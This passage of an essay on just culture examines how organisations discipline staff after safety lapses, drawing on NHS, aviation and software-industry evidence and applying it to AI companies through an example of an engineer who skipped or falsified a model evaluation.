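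An AI company could check in an afternoon whether its own managers reach the same verdicts. It could give ten of them the four variants of the skipped evaluation, have each write down their verdicts independently, and compare the results. If six would dismiss the engineer who obeyed her lead and four would console her, the company shouldn't let a single manager decide a real case.

### Do the tests treat people equally?

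The NHS in England has published figures on ethnicity and discipline since 2016 through its Workforce Race Equality Standard. In 2016, black and minority ethnic staff were 1.56 times as likely as white staff to enter a formal disciplinary process. The ratio fell to 1.37 in 2017, 1.24 in 2018 and 1.14 in 2021. These ratios don't adjust for people's jobs or seniority.

Most of the fall in the ratio came before managers could have made much use of NHS England's *A just culture guide*, which appeared in March 2018, the month in which that year's figures were collected. The older Incident Decision Tree had been available for more than a decade when the ratio stood at 1.56, so having a fair procedure on paper wasn't enough. The published figures also put trusts under pressure, and some trusts added a senior review before any formal case could begin. The national figures don't show how much each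 of these causes contributed to the fall.

The tests also come too late to prevent some unfairness. Archibong and Darr (2010), in *The Involvement of Black and Minority Ethnic Staff in NHS Disciplinary Proceedings*, reported that some managers lacked the confidence to raise problems informally with minority colleagues. A minority nurse could therefore face a formal case over a problem that a manager would have settled informally with another nurse. Many disciplinary cases also concern attendance or behaviour towards colleagues, where nobody would use a tool designed for safety incidents.

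NHS England's *Being fair tool* may do better because no manager can complete it alone, but it is too early to know whether it has changed who gets disciplined.

An AI company would struggle to detect a similar gap. Suppose 30% of its staff belong to ethnic minorities and it sanctions ten people a year. It would expect three to be from minorities if it treated everyone alike, and four if it were as unequal as the NHS in 2016. One extra case a year could easily be due to chance. The company would learn more by checking whom it investigates and how it handled similar departures from protocol by other people. It can also remove names from the files it gives to peer panels, though in a small team the panel may guess who is involved.

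### More reports or fewer accidents?

Reason's practical argument for leniency was that people report more when they don't expect punishment. The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law made air traffic controllers report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported. According to Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

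Danish air traffic controllers filed 60 times as many reports because they were reporting things they had previously kept to themselves, not because flying had become more dangerous. But the law began protecting reporters and made reporting compulsory at the same time, so the figures don't show how much protection alone achieved.

The opposite happened in the Netherlands, where Dekker (2008), in *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?*, cites a 50% drop in incident reports after prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over a near-miss. In New Zealand, pilots began switching off their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors obtained one from a fatal crash in 1995. These were criminal cases, which are more frightening than a written warning from an employer, but an AI company that searches its staff's messages for departures from protocol could still drive useful conversations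 to other channels.

Pilots and managers disagree about how milder consequences would affect reporting. Schuit and Scott asked what would happen if airlines took more action after every incident, anything from a compliment to discipline. They found that 46% of pilots expected less reporting, while 49% of managers expected more. The pilots' answer deserves more weight because they decide whether to report.

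None of this proves that accidents became less frequent. More reports can help only if someone acts on them, which often didn't happen in the NHS, according to *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025). This review of 19 studies found that blame discouraged reporting, but so did a lack of time and feedback. In one study, only 28% of staff who had filed a report heard what action followed, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again.

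A rise in reported errors can be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. The better-led units had more errors on record, the opposite of what she had expected. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then interviewed staff and found that people in those units talked openly about mistakes, while people elsewhere feared getting into trouble. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units probably had more errors on record because staff were more willing to reveal them, not because they made more. With only eight units, she could not rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients.

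Her finding is a problem for anyone who wants to reward teams for low error counts. An AI company that gave a bonus to the team with the fewest reported departures might be rewarding that team for not reporting them.

In 2016 Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England, began asking first who had been hurt and what they needed, rather than which rule someone had broken and who should be punished. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur and colleagues, 2019) describes more reporting of adverse events and fewer suspensions and dismissals after the change, which it estimates saved about £2.5 million a year, or 1% of the trust's costs.

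That estimate is shaky. Salary, legal and termination costs had fallen by about £5 million a year, and Kaur and colleagues assumed that the new approach accounted for half, with no comparable trust to check against. Two of them were senior executives at Mersey Care and a third was Dekker, whose ideas the trust was using. Fewer suspensions are good for staff, and probably for patients who would otherwise lose an experienced nurse, but they don't show that fewer patients came to harm.

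### Who gets to draw the line?

Dekker's main objection to the tests is that people create culpability by choosing one description of an event over others, rather than discovering it in the act. This objection would remain even if every manager applied the tests identically.

He gives the example of a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three of his patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. But one could also say that the country had no good way of integrating foreign surgeons, that nobody regularly checked surgeons' skills the way airlines check pilots', or that the hospital had given him only medical students to assist him. Each description leads to a different remedy. Similarly, one manager could describe the early release as a breach of the rules, another as the result of a badly designed button, and a third as the result of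 an impossible delivery date.

In Dekker's view, the tests don't remove this choice, because someone still has to judge what counts as a "deficiency" in training or as a workable procedure. So he thinks companies should worry less about where to draw the line than about who draws it. He recommends involving professional peers in the decision, having a separate safety department handle incidents instead of the person's direct manager, and telling staff in advance what will happen.

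Dekker is blunter in his 2012 book. *Line Drawing*, Darby's 2012 review of it, quotes him as calling the division into errors, at-risk acts and recklessness "really quite useless" by itself. Dekker also advises organisations to abolish financial and professional penalties after an incident, and to use even retraining only as a last resort, because people quickly come to see it as punishment.

Some evidence supports him on retraining and similar measures. Karanikas and Chionis, in *Exploring the line between the preventive and punitive character of measures*, asked staff at a large aviation organisation which measures were punitive and found sufficient agreement on only half of the measures. A company can describe retraining as support, but the engineer and her colleagues may see it as punishment.

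Dekker's restorative alternative begins by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is responsible for meeting those needs, questions that NHS England borrowed for its 2025 tool. The people hurt by the early release might include a patient, the hospital's staff, the colleagues who spent a weekend containing the damage, and the engineer herself. The patient needs treatment, compensation and an honest explanation. The hospital needs to know that the company has fixed the release tool. The engineer and the director may each owe everyone a full account of what they did.

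Dekker distinguishes holding people accountable from blaming them, and thinks that blame often makes people less accountable because they tell others less. He describes an anaesthetist who gave a patient more of a paralysing drug when he meant to reverse it, because the two vials had the same yellow labels and caps. The patient was unharmed. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same error and never reported it to anyone. Penalising him would have given them another reason to keep quiet and left the look-alike vials in the drawer.

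Restorative practice works less well when someone lies, because a meeting about what people need depends on honest accounts. The engineer who recorded a pass for a test that never ran has already given a false one. It is also unclear who would speak for the victims if an AI model harmed thousands of strangers. And if the company runs the process, it may prefer a sincere apology from an engineer to questions about its launch dates.

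### The case for penalties

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors who had helped build the patient safety movement, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that "no blame" had gone too far. Their article, *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*, used handwashing as an example. Hospitals had explained the rule, installed dispensers and put up posters, yet many doctors still ignored it. Wachter and Pronovost thought that at some point doctors' failure to wash their hands stopped being a problem with the system.

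They proposed penalties for people who kept ignoring a rule, not for those who slipped. The penalties would apply only if the problem was important, good evidence supported the rule, staff knew about it, and the hospital had fixed any obstacles and audited compliance fairly. A doctor who persistently failed to clean their hands might lose the right to treat patients for a week.

Dekker and Thomas Hugh objected in a letter to the same journal in 2010. Dekker had given his reasons in 2008, arguing that threats do more to discourage people from reporting errors than from making them, and that people who knowingly adapt a procedure are often coping with a gap between the written rule and the work.

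The second reason is much stronger for some rules than for others. A nurse who skips handwashing because the nearest sink is two wards away is working around a gap in the system, but a surgeon with a dispenser within reach isn't. The first reason matters less when the company can detect a departure without the person reporting it. If the release log automatically records every early release, the engineer can't hide one by keeping quiet, although she can still hide why she did it.

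Some evidence suggests that accountability can change habits. *Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence* (Talbot et al., 2013) describes a programme at an American medical centre that set goals, involved senior leaders and gave departments money back if they did well. Compliance rose and stayed above 85%, and infections tended to be lower in months with higher compliance. But the financial incentives applied to departments, not individual doctors, and were combined with a great deal of other work. The study supports Wachter and Pronovost's view that a hospital can insist on a rule, but it doesn't show that the hospital should do so by suspending people.

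The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments. The aviation safety site SKYbrary says it is a mistake to equate just culture with no blame. Tony Licu, a safety manager at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, complains in HindSight's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023) that people complicate the idea with "flow diagrams and substitution tests". Yet the manifesto he asks readers to sign says that gross negligence and wilful misconduct, though very rare, cannot be tolerated, so somebody still has to recognise them.

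Wachter and Pronovost have the better argument when a rule is clear, takes little effort to follow and is already enforced for everyone. Recording evaluation results truthfully is such a rule, and waiting for a required test to finish can become one if the company first fixes the schedule and the release tool. Dekker has the better argument when people haven't yet agreed on what good practice is, as when OpenAI's staff advised against stopping the hacking evaluation in June 2026. He is also right that someone must decide which kind of situation it is, but that doesn't make every decision equally good. The Spanish participants agreed with the researchers about recklessness more often than about anything else, so different people seem able to recognize it.

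### Blameless reviews at software companies

Software companies have also tried this approach. In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran engineering operations at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* that Etsy let engineers describe what they had done, and why it had seemed sensible, without fear of punishment. He drew heavily on Dekker. Google later described a similar practice in its guide to running reliable services.

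An incident at GitLab, which hosts other companies' code, shows why engineers like it. On 31 January 2017, an engineer working late to fix a database problem deleted data from the wrong server. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes. When staff tried to restore the data, they found that several of their backup methods had not been working. GitLab published a detailed review that blamed no individual. Dismissing the engineer would have punished a slip without fixing the backups.

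The evidence that such reviews improve reliability is thin. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that companies with open, cooperative cultures also released software faster and more reliably. But their surveys asked staff to describe both the culture and the results, so happy teams may have rated both highly.

Blameless reviews also suit some failures better than others. GitLab's customers lost comments and project data, but the harm was limited. The engineer clearly hadn't meant to cause it and had no reason to lie. A blameless review is less useful when an engineer has falsified an evaluation result, and a company shouldn't promise immunity for that. This is another reason to keep the technical investigation separate from the disciplinary one.

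### What carries over to AI companies

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conditions for a disaster are common across the technology sector. It lists permanent rush work, weak internal controls, concealed risks and cultures in which nobody wants bad news. This description fits the invented engineer with a 78-hour test and a 72-hour schedule. The paper also argues that many popular approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers or customers. Its evidence comes mainly from past disasters and published cases, not from measurements inside AI companies.

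Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. They want companies to give safety staff senior positions and to reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers and, whatever its reasons, its staff may doubt that it wants more critics of this kind.

AI companies may find it harder than airlines to learn from each other's mistakes. Aviation has thousands of pilots, and one airline can learn from another's near-miss. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not employ or license them. AI companies have few specialists and many trade secrets, so a lesson about a failed evaluation may never reach other companies. An outside body could collect reports and remove confidential details, but with so few companies involved, readers might easily guess where a report came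 from.

Staff can also move to a rival within weeks. Dismissal therefore does less to protect the public, since no licensing body would stop a reckless engineer from doing the same job elsewhere. A company that treats staff unfairly also risks losing careful people, who can leave just as easily.

Dekker's question is harder to avoid for AI developers because they have no professional regulator. A British doctor whose employer wants to punish her may get a separate judgement from a regulator outside the hospital. At an AI company, everyone who judges an engineer may answer to the executives who set the launch date. Adding an outsider to the panel, and letting staff help choose that person, would do more for the panel's credibility than adding another step to the flow chart. Schuit and Scott likewise recommend impartial people with expertise in the work.

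Finally, the worst harms from AI may be enormous but rare, which makes it hard to tell whether the tests improve safety. Suppose a company would normally expect two serious breaches in a decade, and better practices cut that to one. Its chance of a decade without a breach would be about 37%, compared with about 14% if nothing had improved (e^−1 and e^−2), so a clean record would be weak evidence that the practices had worked.

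The company can learn faster from small departures if it counts both the ones in its logs and the ones staff report. Suppose the logs show 40 early releases in a year, and staff reported 10 of them. If staff report 30 out of 40 the next year, they trust the system more but are releasing models early just as often. If the logs show only 12 the year after that, and staff report 9, the share reported is still 75% and there are fewer departures. A company that counted only the reports would see a fall from 30 to 9 and might conclude that its staff had become less willing to report.
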